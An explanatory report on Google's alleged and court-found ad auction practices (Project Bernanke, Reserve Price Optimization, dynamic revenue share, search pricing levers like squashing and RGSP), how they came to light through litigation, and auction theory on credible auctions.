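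Under a version called Bell, Google allegedly cut the revenue of publishers that did not give AdX preferential access through Dynamic Allocation, and spent the money on bids for other publishers' impressions. The states allege that Google projected an extra $140 million a year from Bell. Of the three versions, Bell is the closest to the exclusionary conduct in the Virginia case, because a publisher could avoid the loss by favouring AdX.

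### Disclosure and Google's reply

The states allege that Google never told publishers or advertisers about Bernanke, Global Bernanke or Bell. The programme became public in April 2021 through a redaction error. ChannelNews' *Texas Files Updated Antitrust Suit Against Google* reported Google's reply that the suit misunderstood how the project worked. Androbreak's *A group of US states file amended antitrust lawsuit against Google*, relaying a Reuters report, says a spokesperson called it an improvement to "optimize" advertisers' bids. That description fits auction B but omits the source of the money.

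In court, Google argued that the states had not shown that any customer would have acted differently had it known. But in auction A, a publisher could have recovered 90 cents of the missing dollar by raising its floor to $7.90. The same floor would have blocked the sale in auction B, where Google Ads entered $7.50. The publisher couldn't weigh the gain in auction A against the lost sale in auction B without knowing that Google was dropping bids.

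No court has settled the matter. In New York, Judge Castel wrote that Google had "misled display-ad auction participants" through Bernanke, but he was again taking the states' allegations as true. In Virginia, Judge Brinkema did not hold Bernanke unlawful. PubMatic's list of the practices she did hold unlawful, with page references to her opinion, includes DRS but not Bernanke. The programme ran in Google Ads, on the buying side of the market, where she had not found a monopoly.

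### Reserve Price Optimization

The states allege that in 2015 Google dropped AdX's original policy of adding no floors of its own. Google's new programme, Reserve Price Optimization (RPO), set a separate floor for each buyer based on that buyer's past bids.

Suppose an advertiser values a certain kind of impression at $10 and, following the usual advice for a second-price auction, always bids $10. Its only rival bids $4, and the publisher's floor is lower than that. The advertiser should win and pay $4. But Google has learned from earlier auctions that this advertiser regularly bids about $10, and it sets the advertiser's floor at $9. The advertiser still wins but pays $9. After AdX's 20% fee, the publisher receives $7.20 instead of $3.20, and Google keeps $1.80 instead of 80 cents.

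If the prediction is right, therefore, both the publisher and Google gain at the advertiser's expense. But the publisher may lose if it is wrong. Suppose this reader is worth only $8 to the advertiser, and it bids no more than that. Its bid falls below the $9 floor, so the rival wins for at most $4 or the impression goes unsold.

Within a single auction, the advertiser can't lower a floor that Google has already set, so it might as well bid what the impression is worth. But over a series of auctions, its bids determine its future floors. Suppose Google always sets the floor at nine-tenths of an advertiser's usual bid. An advertiser who regularly bids $6 instead of $10 faces a floor of $5.40 instead of $9, which saves it $3.60 on each impression it would win with either bid. It loses some impressions to rivals who bid between $6 and $10, but if such rivals are rare, it does better by bidding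 $6.

According to the State of Texas, a Google employee commented internally that RPO "undermine[d] the whole idea of second price auctions." Texas also says employees recognised that bidders would shade their bids, as in a first-price auction, if Google disclosed RPO. The states put RPO's additional revenue for Google at $250 million a year.

The states explain why secrecy mattered by comparing RPO to an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid plus one dollar. Bidders who know about the extra dollar all bid a dollar less, so the outcome stays the same. If the auctioneer adds it secretly, they pay more and assume that their rivals have become more aggressive. RPO was harder to notice than a fixed dollar because the extra amount varied.

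### Did Google announce RPO?

The dispute centres on a blog post that Google published on 12 May 2016, about a year after RPO's alleged launch. Google says half of the post announces RPO. The states reply that the post discusses reserve prices in general and does not come close to explaining how RPO worked or how it differed from a second-price auction.

The states also cite Google's response to a Digiday article about its handling of floors. A spokesperson, Andrea Faville, said the description did not match anything in Google's current products or future plans. The states call this false because RPO was already running. Google replies that Faville was answering a different inquiry. Even on the states' account, there was some public reporting about floors while the programme was running, but a bidder would have needed more than that to know that its own past bids were setting its prices.

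Castel dismissed the antitrust claims over RPO but thought the allegations described deception. If they were true, he wrote, Google had "secretly manipulated the price floors set by publishers" and advertisers had overpaid without knowing it. PubMatic's list of the practices condemned in Virginia does not include RPO, so the case against it rests on allegations and the internal comments that the states quote.

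The states allege that RPO continues in some form under the codename Bulbasaur. After AdX moved to first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid, a personal floor could no longer raise the price of a bid that cleared it. It could still reject low bids, which would push a buyer to bid higher next time.

### Who gained, who lost and what they could see

| | Dynamic revenue share | Project Bernanke | Reserve Price Optimization |
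|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Enrolment from 2014 (alleged), announced in part in 2016 | Launched in 2013 (alleged), public from 2021 | Launched in 2015 (alleged), announced in May 2016 according to Google |
| Standing of the evidence | Found by the Virginia court; recovery of discounts described in testimony and alleged by the states | Charging scheme alleged; overall results in a 2014 exhibit | Alleged, with internal comments quoted by the states |
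| Who gained | Google; AdX advertisers who won extra impressions; publishers whose impressions would have gone unsold | Google; its clients with weaker bids; publishers in auctions like B | Google; publishers when the bid cleared the higher floor |
| Who lost | Rival exchanges; publishers who paid more than 20% or gave up a similar offer elsewhere | Advertisers using other tools; publishers in auctions like A | Advertisers who bid their true value; publishers when the higher floor stopped a sale |
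| What the winning advertiser could see | Its bid and its bill, but not the fee | A bill consistent with a second-price auction | A higher bill, as if a rival had bid more |
| What the publisher could see | Its payout, but not the fee on each impression | Its payout, but not the dropped bid or the subsidy | Its payout, but not the separate floor for each buyer |
| What a losing bidder or rival exchange could see | That it had lost | That it had lost | That it had lost |

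## Did advertisers notice when Google raised prices in its search auction?

Advertisers on Google's search engine could see that clicks were getting more expensive, but not how much of the increase came from Google's changes to the auction. The large buyers who testified about the increases had kept spending anyway. Google knew much more, because it had run experiments on how advertisers react to higher prices.

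The evidence comes from the search case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, where Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in August 2024. Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make its search engine the default. In the *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that set the remedies, Mehta wrote that these agreements had enabled Google to earn monopoly profits from text ads, the written ads that appear with search results. He had found in the 2024 ruling that Google could raise text-ad prices without meaningful competitive constraint, and that it had tried to keep its increases small enough for advertisers to mistake them for ordinary fluctuation.

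### How Google ranks and prices a search ad

Search advertisers pay only when someone clicks their ad. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 16 (Afternoon Session)* (2023), Adam Juda, a Google vice president who worked on the auction's design, explained how Google chooses ads. A search for overnight flowers may match thousands of advertisers' keywords. Google narrows them to a few hundred, scores those, and shows at most four text ads above the results, all within a quarter of a second.

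The score combines the advertiser's bid with three predictions: how likely the user is to click, how good the ad's wording is, and how relevant the page behind it is. In simplified form:

score = bid × predicted click rate − quality charge

The quality charge, which Google calls beta, is higher for lower-quality ads. In Juda's example, the highest of four bidders offered $4 a click but scored minus 5, so her ad would not have appeared even with no other bidders.

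Each winner pays the lowest bid that would have kept their place. Another of Juda's bidders offered $2 but paid $1.58, because that was enough to match the next advertiser's score. The last of the three winners had nobody behind her, so she paid 83 cents, the bid that would have brought her score to zero.

A second example, with invented numbers, shows how Google could change these prices. A national florist and a local florist each bid $5 a click. For every 100 times their ads appear, Google expects 10 clicks for the national florist and six for the local one, and it applies a quality charge of $10 to each. Their scores are 40 (10 × $5 − $10) and 20 (6 × $5 − $10). The national florist comes first and pays $3.00 a click, the bid at which its score would have equaled the local florist's.

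### Format pricing, squashing and RGSP

Advertisers can extend a text ad with what Google calls formats, such as links to particular pages of their site. Formats attract more clicks but push other ads and results down the page. *Format pricing* raises the quality charge for a larger ad. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Public Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 5 (Afternoon Session)* (2023), Jerry Dischler, the head of Google's ads business, compared it to a newspaper charging more for a half-page ad than for a quarter-page ad. According to Juda, when Google introduced formats, advertisers received more clicks for roughly the same total spending, while Google paid for the engineers and machines and earned almost nothing extra.

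That is a reason to charge something for formats, but it doesn't determine how much. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Closing Statement*, a slide deck whose quotations the government's lawyers chose, includes a 2017 exhibit on Momiji, a format-pricing launch. In the exhibit, Google's staff called format pricing their "best knob to engender large price increases." They expected most of the gains to come from ads in first place, but admitted they had no way to say what formats should cost there.

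*Squashing* raises the score of an advertiser whose predicted click rate is well below the highest one in the auction. This moves the runner-up closer to the winner, who then has to pay more to stay ahead. Juda defended it by comparing clicks to votes on baseball players. If 60 of 61 baseball executives prefer a .300 hitter to a .250 hitter, the vote makes the first player look 60 times as good, although his average is only 20% higher. Clicks can exaggerate differences in ad quality in the same way, and Google didn't want that to entrench particular advertisers.

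In a 2017 exhibit, Google's staff also described squashing as a way to recover revenue lost on launches that helped users and advertisers. Another exhibit from that year included a warning that squashing could hurt users and weaken advertisers' incentive to improve their ads. Dischler agreed that the winner paid more on average.

The randomized generalized second-price auction (RGSP) sometimes swaps two ads whose scores are close. Juda gave the example of two moving companies with scores of 20 and 19.9. A half-percent lead might get the first company 20% to 30% more clicks, so Google would swap the two about half the time. Google's own economic expert, Mark Israel, acknowledged that this gives an advertiser who badly wants first place a reason to bid higher and increase its lead. Dischler, who was less sure of the details, thought advertisers could not avoid the randomization.

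The table applies each change separately to the national florist, which keeps first place and bids $5 throughout.

| Change to the auction | National florist's price per click | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | |
| Format pricing adds $3 to its quality charge | $3.30 | 10% |
| Squashing adds 5 points to the local florist's score | $3.50 | 17% |
| RGSP swaps ads whose scores are less than 10 points apart, and the florist pays the lowest bid that rules out a swap | $4.00 | 33% |

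Dischler defended RGSP by saying that Google might learn from the swaps. Without them, he said, Amazon would always come first and Google would never find out whether another advertiser was better. But in notes from 2019, the year Google launched RGSP, staff wrote that it did not directly affect quality and that they had not seen quality improve through the exploration the swaps allowed. They had clearer evidence of its effect on revenue, and a 2021 exhibit described RGSP as "a better pricing knob than format pricing."

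### How large were the increases?

The figures in the record differ in kind as well as size, and only some of them measure prices.

| Change | Reported effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Some launches before September 2020 | Prices up 5% for the typical advertiser | Dischler's 2020 deposition |
| Increases on some searches | Prices up 10%, which Dischler called "possible" | Trial testimony |
| Unnamed launches | 15% | 2017 exhibit |
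| Gamma Yellow | 20% on mobile phones, on average | 2017 exhibit |
| Momiji | Prices up for the typical advertiser | Trial testimony |
| RGSP | Initially at least 10% more revenue per thousand searches | 2021 exhibit |

Dischler's account changed between his deposition and the trial. At trial, he said he knew of an experiment that had affected the typical advertiser's prices by 5%, but not of a launch (a change put into general use) that had done so. The government's lawyer then read out the deposition, in which Dischler had agreed that some launches had raised prices by that much. He had also said that the most recent 5% increase had probably led Google to sell fewer ads.

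Dischler told the court that a 15% price increase would be "very dangerous" because advertisers might move their budgets to Facebook or TikTok. But in 2020, when asked whether Google would keep enough advertisers for a 15% increase to raise its revenue, he had said he had no reason to think it wouldn't.

Google sometimes raised prices in response to revenue targets. In May 2019, when search revenue was below plan, Dischler wrote to colleagues that his team was "shaking the cushions on launches." He testified that he had been looking for creative ways to meet the quarter's targets, including quality changes that would also help users.

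The government's slides show that the cost per click more than doubled between 2013 and 2021, according to Google's own US price index. That increase reflects everything that moves prices, such as stronger competition among advertisers and better ads, so it doesn't show how much the three levers contributed.

### What advertisers saw and what they did

Google gives advertisers reports on their average cost per click, which they can break down by hour, day and country. An advertiser would see a price increase in these reports. To find its cause, the advertiser would also need the runner-up's score and its own quality charge, and Google discloses neither. The quality score from 1 to 10 that Google shows advertisers is a general guide, not the number it uses in the auction. Google also doesn't tell advertisers whether a rival or the floor set their price.

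Suppose the national florist's price rises from $3.00 to $3.50 overnight. Squashing could have caused the increase, or the local florist could have raised its bid from $5.00 to $5.83. In both cases, the national florist's report shows the same number of clicks at the same higher price.

Dischler testified that Google tended not to tell advertisers about pricing changes, including reductions. According to a 2017 exhibit, Google ruled out any "proactive communication" about Momiji and would not give its sales team a list of the advertisers it would affect. Even an advertiser who asked its Google sales representative about a sudden price increase might not have got an answer.

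RGSP was a partial exception. Juda identified a paragraph on a public Google help page as a description of it. But in a 2018 exhibit, staff discussing how to explain RGSP wrote that they did not want to have to say "we randomize," because of how advertisers would perceive it. They listed as one advantage that it could raise prices in small steps over time, which they nicknamed "inflation."

The large buyers in the government's slides had noticed that prices were rising or had planned for it. Joshua Lowcock, global chief media officer at the advertising group IPG, testified that the cost of clicks on Google's text ads had risen and that his clients had not moved their spending away. He would not advise them to leave over a 5% increase. Tracy-Ann Lim, who runs media buying at JPMorgan Chase, said the bank did not move money between search and social media when their relative costs changed.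 She also could not shift more spending to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, if it offered better returns, because the bank already bought about as much there as Bing's volume allowed.

These customers are large and sophisticated, and the government picked the excerpts to show that they had few alternatives. Small businesses might have reacted differently, but if buyers with their own media departments stayed, Google had little reason to expect smaller customers to leave over an increase of a few percent.

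### Google's replies

After Dischler testified, a Google spokesperson told Search Engine Land that advertisers never pay more than their maximum bid and that Google's improvements make ads more relevant. In the florist example, the first point is true whether a click costs $3.00 or $4.00. With a maximum bid of $5, Google could raise the florist's price from $3.00 to $5, an increase of two-thirds, without exceeding the bid.

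Juda said that advertisers unhappy with their costs could lower their bids, improve their ads, or stop advertising. As in the display auctions, a lower bid doesn't reduce the price of the same place. If squashing has raised the florist's price to $3.50, lowering its bid would save the florist money only if it bid below $3.50 and gave up first place. Improving the ad can lower the price, but squashing reduces the reward for a better click rate.

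Google mainly argued that prices should be adjusted for quality. A click that is more likely to lead to a sale is worth more, so a higher price can still be a better deal. Israel accepted that average prices had risen, but argued that Google had tried to measure something like a quality-adjusted price with an internal figure called Excess CPC. Google began that project in 2018 and paused it in late 2019. Israel had not separately studied how much of the increase came from better quality.

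The study would have been hard to do. In a 2019 exhibit, Google's staff wrote that they had tried and failed to get good estimates of what a click was worth to an advertiser. Juda described some of Google's increases as finding "more fair prices," but without those estimates the company had no reliable way to know which price was fair. Some of the increases may well have reflected better ads. Despite that argument, Mehta found that Google earned monopoly profits from text ads.

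### Measuring what advertisers would notice

Google normally tests a change on a small share of searches, then on 10% and 50%, before applying it to all of them. Juda said that Google's estimates of long-term revenue account for how advertisers are likely to respond.

Michael Whinston, an MIT economist who testified for the government, said that Google had also artificially raised and lowered prices to see how its revenue changed. It found that about half of an increase "stuck," so raising prices by 10% would bring in 5% more revenue. That means advertisers would buy about 4.5% fewer clicks.

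A 2017 exhibit on Gamma Yellow shows that Google's staff believed a 10% price increase was safe because advertisers' costs already fluctuated so much. Advertisers accounting for half of all spending saw their costs change by more than 10% from one week to the next. The staff wrote of earlier launches, "We've launched things at 15% and heard nothing."

Some advertisers who said nothing may have noticed the price increases and decided that they had nowhere better to go. In 2019, Google's staff were reassured by a longer experiment with a price increase that advertisers could detect. Spending held up about as well as it had over six weeks, and a separate study found that advertisers noticed and reacted to changes within six weeks. In a 2017 exhibit, staff argued that they should worry more about advertisers perceiving a change in Google's prices than about advertisers comparing its returns with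 those of other channels.

The weekly fluctuation that hides a price increase from an advertiser is much less of a problem for Google. Google can apply a new rule to some auctions and the old rule to others in the same week, so holidays and rivals' promotions affect both groups and largely cancel out in the comparison. The advertiser can only compare this week with last week. Google can therefore measure increases that its customers would have trouble detecting, and it can repeat them. Four increases of 5% compound to almost 22%, although each is well within the change many advertisers see in a normal week.

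An advertiser would need many clicks to detect even one of those 5% increases, and it would not know when to start looking. In 2025, Mehta ordered Google to publicly disclose material changes to its auctions, which he intended to stop Google from raising prices by "secretly fine-tuning" the auctions. Advertisers should then at least know when material changes were made.

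## How did the hidden changes come to light?

Mehta's disclosure order resulted from a trial, and most of what outsiders know about Google's display programmes also comes from lawsuits. As far as the court record shows, no bidder or publisher worked out Project Bernanke from its own data. State and federal lawyers used legal powers to obtain Google's internal documents. The contents became public in stages between 2020 and 2025, including one accidental disclosure.

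### A complaint in black bars

When Texas and other states sued Google in December 2020, the public could read little of their evidence. According to Fortune's *All That's Redacted in the Texas Lawsuit Against Google* (2020), black bars covered every code name, every quotation from a Google email or memo, Google's share of the digital ad market and, in a couple of places, the states' legal reasoning. At least twice, something hidden in one part of the complaint appeared in full later.

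The states already had the code names because attorneys general can demand documents from a company before suing it, but publishers and advertisers had to wait to learn the names.

### The failed redaction of April 2021

Project Bernanke became public through Google's answer to the states' complaint. A defendant in an American civil case has to admit or deny each allegation, so its answer can confirm what the complaint only asserts. Google filed its answer in early April 2021 but failed to properly redact the confidential passages in the copy it uploaded to the public docket. Business Insider's *Google's secretive 'Project Bernanke' reportedly used data from outside advertisers* (2021) credits the news service MLex with noticing the mistake midweek. The Wall Street Journal followed with a report on Saturday, 10 April, according to PYMNTS's *Google’s “Project Bernanke,” Which Used Outsider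 Data To Boots Own Ads*. The judge let Google refile the document under seal.

Fox Business also ran the Journal's story, under the title *Google’s secret ‘Project Bernanke’ revealed in Texas antitrust case*. Google had acknowledged that the programme existed and that its details "are not disclosed to publishers." It said the programme used past bids made through Google Ads to adjust its clients' bids, so that they would win impressions that would otherwise have gone to rival buying tools. It also accepted as accurate a 2013 presentation that projected $230 million in revenue from the programme that year.

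Those points therefore rest on Google's own account as well as the states' allegations, although the $230 million was a forecast. Google denied doing anything improper and called its bid data "comparable to data maintained by other buying tools." A spokesman also cited a British regulator's analysis, which concluded that Google did not appear to have an advantage.

The leak did not show where the money for the higher bids came from. Texas had likened the programme to insider trading, and Business Insider and PYMNTS both reported that Google had used data from outside advertisers. These accounts made it sound as if Google was spying on its rivals' bids. By the end of 2021, the states had filed an amended complaint that traced the money to bids that Google's own clients had made and Google had dropped.

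The same filing revealed the terms of Jedi Blue, an agreement with Facebook that allegedly guaranteed Facebook a fixed share of auction wins. Google acknowledged promising "commercially reasonable efforts" to ensure that Facebook could identify 80% of mobile users and 60% of desktop users, excluding those using Apple's Safari browser. In return, Facebook had to spend at least $500 million in the fourth year and make similar efforts to win 10% of the auctions in which it bid. Such a promise from a bidder is much weaker than a guarantee from the auctioneer. Judge Castel later dismissed the states' antitrust claim over the agreement.

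### From unsealed complaint to court finding

In January 2022, a federal judge in New York unsealed most of a later version of the complaint. AdExchanger's *The Industry Bristles From Latest Unredacted ‘Revelations’ In Google Antitrust Suit* highlighted three programmes: Bernanke, dynamic revenue share (DRS) and Reserve Price Optimization (RPO). France's competition authority had already described part of one of them in a settlement of 7 June 2021, when it found that AdX had varied its fee according to how much competition it faced. Google did not contest the facts in that settlement.

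The Department of Justice released many of its exhibits before the September 2024 trial in Virginia, so outsiders could read whole documents instead of sentences chosen for a complaint. Judge Brinkema issued her opinion on 17 April 2025, and its findings included DRS, which until then had been an allegation. She also recounted the history of display-ad technology, according to Simpson Thacher's *District Court Rules Google Is a Monopolist in Ad Tech* (2025).

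The table includes two of the search programmes for comparison. Most launches can be dated only to a year, so the last column gives the difference in calendar years and could be off by almost a year in either direction.

| Programme | Launch | First public trace | When outsiders could read how it worked | Firmest confirmation | Years from launch to explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Bernanke | 2013 (Google's account) | April 2021, failed redaction | 2021, amended complaint | Google's answer, for its existence and non-disclosure | 8 |
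| Global Bernanke | 2015 (alleged) | 2021, amended complaint | 2021, amended complaint | None | 6 |
| Dynamic revenue share | 2014 (alleged) | Summer 2016, Google's partial announcement | January 2022, unsealed complaint | Virginia ruling, April 2025 | 8 |
| Reserve Price Optimization | 2015 (alleged) | May 2016, Google's blog post (disputed) | January 2022, unsealed complaint | None | 7 |
| Momiji (search) | 2017 (exhibit) | 2023 trial | 2023 trial | Exhibits and testimony | 6 |
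| RGSP (search) | 2019 (exhibit) | Google help page, undated | 2023 trial | Exhibits and testimony | 4 |

If Google's 2016 announcements count as disclosure, the lags shorten to about two years for DRS and one for RPO. But the DRS announcement left out the later recovery of discounts. The lag before a court addressed DRS in a ruling was about 11 years.

AdX had moved to first-price auctions by the time the explanations came. Dropping the second bid does not lower the price in a first-price auction, so a publisher who read about Bernanke in 2021 could not recover anything by changing its floors and could only sue over past sales.

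### What had the industry suspected?

Few people in the business said they were surprised. "Revelation implies surprise," Nicole Lesko of the publisher Dotdash Meredith told AdExchanger after the 2022 unsealing. Alessandro De Zanche, a consultant, thought it would be laughable for a publisher to call the news an "aha" moment, because media owners had known for over a decade that they were losing money in open auctions.

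People outside Google had some evidence of the changes. Publishers' revenue had risen when they adopted header bidding, and rivals had complained publicly about Last Look by 2016. Buyers also saw odd prices. In Digiday's *Google antitrust trial reveals the ‘succeed at all costs’ culture*, Jed Dederick of The Trade Desk, which runs a rival buying tool, recalls the confusion when Google introduced Open Bidding. He compares the pricing to Coca-Cola charging a corner shop 70 cents and Walmart $1, which made no sense to his company "unless there was something else happening."

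A publisher could suspect from such signs that Google generally favoured AdX, but could not determine whether it was facing dropped bids, a variable fee or a separate price floor for each buyer. The difference matters because a publisher loses from a dropped bid but often gains from a separate floor for each buyer.

Even after the complaint was unsealed, Chris Kane of the consultancy Jounce Media doubted that anyone outside Google would ever know whether the variable fee helped or hurt publishers' revenue. In Kane's view, outsiders knew only that the fee moved spending from other exchanges to AdX. To measure its effect on revenue, they would need to compare similar auctions with and without the fee.

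### Names, experiments and motives

Google could make that comparison, and the government's experts got access to its results through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents, data and testimony.

The first gain was learning the programmes' code names. No outsider would have guessed that Google called a floor-setting programme Bulbasaur. A publisher's lawyers who ask for all documents about low payouts can expect a long argument over what the request covers, whereas Google can run a search if they ask for every document containing "Bernanke." The documents they receive may mention other programmes, such as Bell, whose names they can use in the next request.

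The second gain was evidence from experiments. Gabriel Weintraub, a Stanford professor, testified for the government. According to Brattle, the consulting firm that supported him and five other government experts, he used the results of Google's internal A/B tests to estimate how much business the company's conduct had taken from rival ad-tech firms. These tests run a new rule and the old one side by side. Weintraub also used third-party data. A rival could have measured its own loss of business without this evidence, but it could not have switched off Google's rule for half the auctions to find out how much of the loss the rule had caused.

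The tests also have limits. Google chose what to measure, and a short test may miss what happens when publishers later change their price floors or buyers change their bids.

Internal messages also gave the court evidence of motive. Google presented Exchange Bidding, the early form of Open Bidding, as an improvement for publishers, but in an email shown at trial, a Google employee called it "a hack to stem the bleeding" caused by header bidding, Digiday reported. In 2018, Payam Shodjai, a senior product director, wrote that the problem was the existence of header bidding, rather than Google's buying tool purchasing ads through it, and added a smiley.

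The government also showed an email in which David Rosenblatt, then head of DoubleClick, hoped to "crush the other networks." An ambitious executive in an honest business might write the same thing. The message about Exchange Bidding is better evidence because it gives a reason for a particular product.

### Reading the source code

R. Ravi, the Carnegie Mellon professor who explained "truthful DRS" at the trial, analysed the source code of several Google products. A reviewer can learn things from code that can't be determined from payment records. For example, a publisher that receives $8.08 cannot tell whether the bid was $9.50 with a 15% fee or $10.10 with the usual 20%. A reviewer could find the instruction in the code that checks whether the bid, after the usual fee, would fall below the floor, and lowers the fee if it would.

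The reviewer would still need to establish when that version of the code was running and which publishers it applied to. They would also need auction logs or test results to determine how often the instruction took effect and how much money it moved. If the software relies on machine learning, as truthful DRS did to choose the fee, the reviewer also needs the trained model.

On cross-examination, Google's lawyer suggested that Ravi had cherry-picked his analysis. Ravi replied that his figures came from Google's own documents and that he had studied the products with the largest effect on the auctions. That was a sensible way to choose, but his work therefore cannot show whether Google's changes were harmful overall, since those with smaller effects may have helped publishers or advertisers. Outsiders also cannot repeat his review, because the code remains confidential.

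### Deleted chats and privilege labels

Discovery can recover only what a company has kept. By default, Google deleted many internal chats after 24 hours, and for years it left employees to decide which to save, even after litigation required it to preserve evidence.

At the end of her opinion, Brinkema criticised Google for systematically disregarding the rules on preserving evidence and misusing attorney-client privilege, conduct she wrote "may well be sanctionable." She imposed no sanction, because the testimony and surviving documents were enough to hold Google liable. In his 2024 search ruling, Mehta also declined to punish Google for the missing chats, but warned that a company that leaves its employees to decide what to preserve does so "at its own peril."

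Neither judge needed to assume that the lost chats were damaging to Google. The evidence on Bernanke and RPO, which neither court held unlawful, therefore still has a gap, and the missing messages might have supported either the states' account or Google's.

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. Labelling a business document "privileged" does not make it privileged, but the label can keep the document from the other side until someone challenges it. The 2014 slides on Bernanke's results carry such a label, although they report revenue and payouts. Their estimate that total payouts to publishers rose is some of the best evidence in Google's favour. If the label had kept the slides out of the trial, the public would have been left with the states' allegation of heavy losses for particular publishers.

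### What the lawsuits left out

The contrast between the slides and the allegation also shows how much depends on who selects the evidence. Lawyers write complaints to win cases, so they quote the most damaging passages they can find.

Commentators can also disagree about whether the abuse was sending a second bid or withholding it. Ari Paparo, a former Google executive, has written that AdWords deliberately sent two bids into AdX auctions to prop up the young exchange. PPC Land's *European Commission releases public Google adtech decision as structural remedies loom* (2026) presents this as a way of overcharging advertisers. The states, however, complain that under Bernanke, Google stopped passing on the second bid. If that bid came from a real client, the announced second-price rule required Google to send it.

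The evidence is also mostly about Google. Kane expected every other exchange to copy Google's variable fee and advised publishers and marketers to assume that more of their auctions would work that way. No government has taken those exchanges to a comparable trial, so the lawsuits don't establish whether Google's auctions were less honest than theirs.

### The European Commission's findings

The European Commission opened its own investigation in June 2021 and sent Google formal objections two years later. The complainants included the European Publishers Council and Equativ, a rival ad-tech firm. The Commission's decision, *Case AT.40670* (2025), is dated 5 September 2025, but a public version did not appear until mid-January 2026. That version runs to 363 pages, with confidential passages removed. The Commission labelled it provisional because of the editing, but the decision's findings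 were already final, subject to appeal.

The Commission largely agreed with Brinkema on the rules built into DFP. It found that First Look, Last Look and the Unified Pricing Rules had favoured AdX, according to Digiday's *The EC further pushes to rein-in Google’s ad tech monopoly*. SCL's *European Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices* dates the abuse from at least 2014 to 2025.

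The Commission defined the markets differently from Brinkema. It treated Google Ads and DV360 as part of one market for buying tools, and it found Google dominant there as well as in ad servers. Brinkema had found no monopoly in buying tools. The Commission could therefore condemn conduct on the buying side more directly. For example, it found that Google Ads steered its advertisers' spending to AdX even when this was not in their interest.

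The decision adds less on the hidden programmes. Digiday's list of the findings mentions neither Bernanke nor RPO. PPC Land includes DRS and dates it to around 2015, a year later than the states do. But PPC Land's account of the decision mixes in American court material, so it is weak evidence for the later date.

It is somewhat reassuring that two authorities reached similar conclusions, but they were investigating the same company and probably read many of the same documents. The Commission also both investigates and decides its cases. Google has appealed, disputing the Commission's definition of the markets, its finding of dominance and its account of the conduct. In *The European Commission announcement about our advertising technology* (2023), Google had dismissed the Commission's objections as old claims about a narrow part of its business.

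The European Commission (2025) notes that its decisions are binding proof in damages cases before national courts. In New York, Judge Castel will let juries hear major publishers' claims that Google's conduct over AdX harmed them (Claims Journal, *Google Faces $3.2 Billion Damage Claims on Ad-Tech Monopoly*, 2026). Those trials could make more of Google's documents public.

The Commission and Brinkema disagreed most clearly about DV360's practice of bidding less on other exchanges. Under Project Poirot, which began in 2017, DV360 cut those bids by up to 90% while exempting AdX, according to PPC Land. In a court filing cited by PPC Land, Dotdash Meredith said that exchanges used in header bidding lost 20% to 30% of their revenue, while Google's own display platform lost 1.9%. The Commission found that DV360 had lowered its bids to discourage header bidding and divert spending to AdX. Brinkema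 considered Poirot a reasonable way to protect advertisers from unfair auctions.

Exempting AdX protected advertisers only if AdX ran an honest second-price auction. The states allege that RPO was already running on AdX by 2017, which would have given DV360 a reason to bid less there too. If they are right, protecting advertisers cannot fully explain the exemption.

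## Why can a bidder be overcharged and see nothing wrong in its own records?

An advertiser could not have told from its own bills whether AdX ran an honest second-price auction in 2017. Vickrey, who proposed the format for sealed bids, conceded in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) that it might be less "self-policing" than a first-price auction. A seller could submit a late false bid just under the highest, so he wanted a trustworthy third party to hold the bids and the winner to see the second-highest bid.

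He also described a fraud against the seller. The seller's agent and the top bidder could pay the second bidder to keep quiet, then settle at the third-highest bid. The states allege that under Project Bernanke, Google also paid publishers based on the third-highest bid.

An auctioneer in Connecticut admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. Vickrey had expected "no real difficulty" in preventing this first kind of cheating. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) retells the story and gives a theory of why the customer couldn't have known.

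### A second bid that nobody made

Suppose the shoe retailer bids $10 CPM, the hotel chain bids $5, and the publisher's floor is $4. The retailer should pay $5, but the operator, having seen both bids, reports a second bid of $9. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni, 2024) uses the same three bids to illustrate the problem. With a 20% fee, the parties see the following.

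| Party | What it sees | An honest auction that would look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | It bid $10, won and paid $9 | A rival bid $9 |
| Hotel chain | It bid $5 and lost | The retailer bid $10 |
| Publisher | It received $7.20 | The second-highest bid was $9 |

The publisher gains from the overcharge, as it can from Reserve Price Optimization, because an honest sale would have paid it only $4.00. It knows its own floor and could help the retailer check the price, but it has a financial reason not to.

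Akbarpour and Li call a breach like this a safe deviation. It has to pass the following test for every bidder, whatever the true values are:

what the bidder sees under the deviation = what it would see under the honest rules, for some possible values of the other bidders

An operator's deviation from the auction rules is safe if each bidder has an innocent explanation for what it sees, even if the explanations given to different bidders contradict each other. An auction is credible if no safe deviation raises the operator's expected revenue. The second-price auction is not credible, because the operator could charge the retailer any price up to its $10 bid and claim that another bidder had come close.

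### Credible, truthful or sealed-bid

An auction is *sealed-bid* if each bidder acts once, without learning what the others have done. It is *truthful* if each bidder's best choice is to bid its true value, whatever the others do. Akbarpour and Li proved that no revenue-maximising auction is sealed-bid, truthful and credible at once.

The theorem covers the sale of one item by an operator who communicates with each bidder privately. Each bidder knows its own value for the item, and these values are drawn independently from the same distribution. Only the winner pays. A technical condition on the distribution ensures that the operator earns most by selling to the highest bidder, provided that bidder meets a correctly set price floor.

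Most of the proof follows from the fact that a bidder in a sealed-bid auction can't object to a price it might have had to pay anyway. If the retailer's $10 bid could honestly win at either $5 or $9, depending on the other bids, the operator can charge $9 every time. So in a credible sealed-bid auction, the winner's payment must depend only on its own bid. But then the winner could save money by bidding less, so the auction isn't truthful. If the highest bidder must also win, only the first-price auction remains.

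An ascending auction, in which the price rises until one bidder is left, is truthful and credible but takes many rounds. Its operator never learns how much more the winner would have paid. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $12, which makes the best floor $6. The retailer's last rival drops out at $8. If the operator invents another rival and raises the price to $9, the retailer has a three-quarters chance of staying in. The operator's expected revenue falls from $8 to $6.75, because it has no other buyer if the retailer quits.

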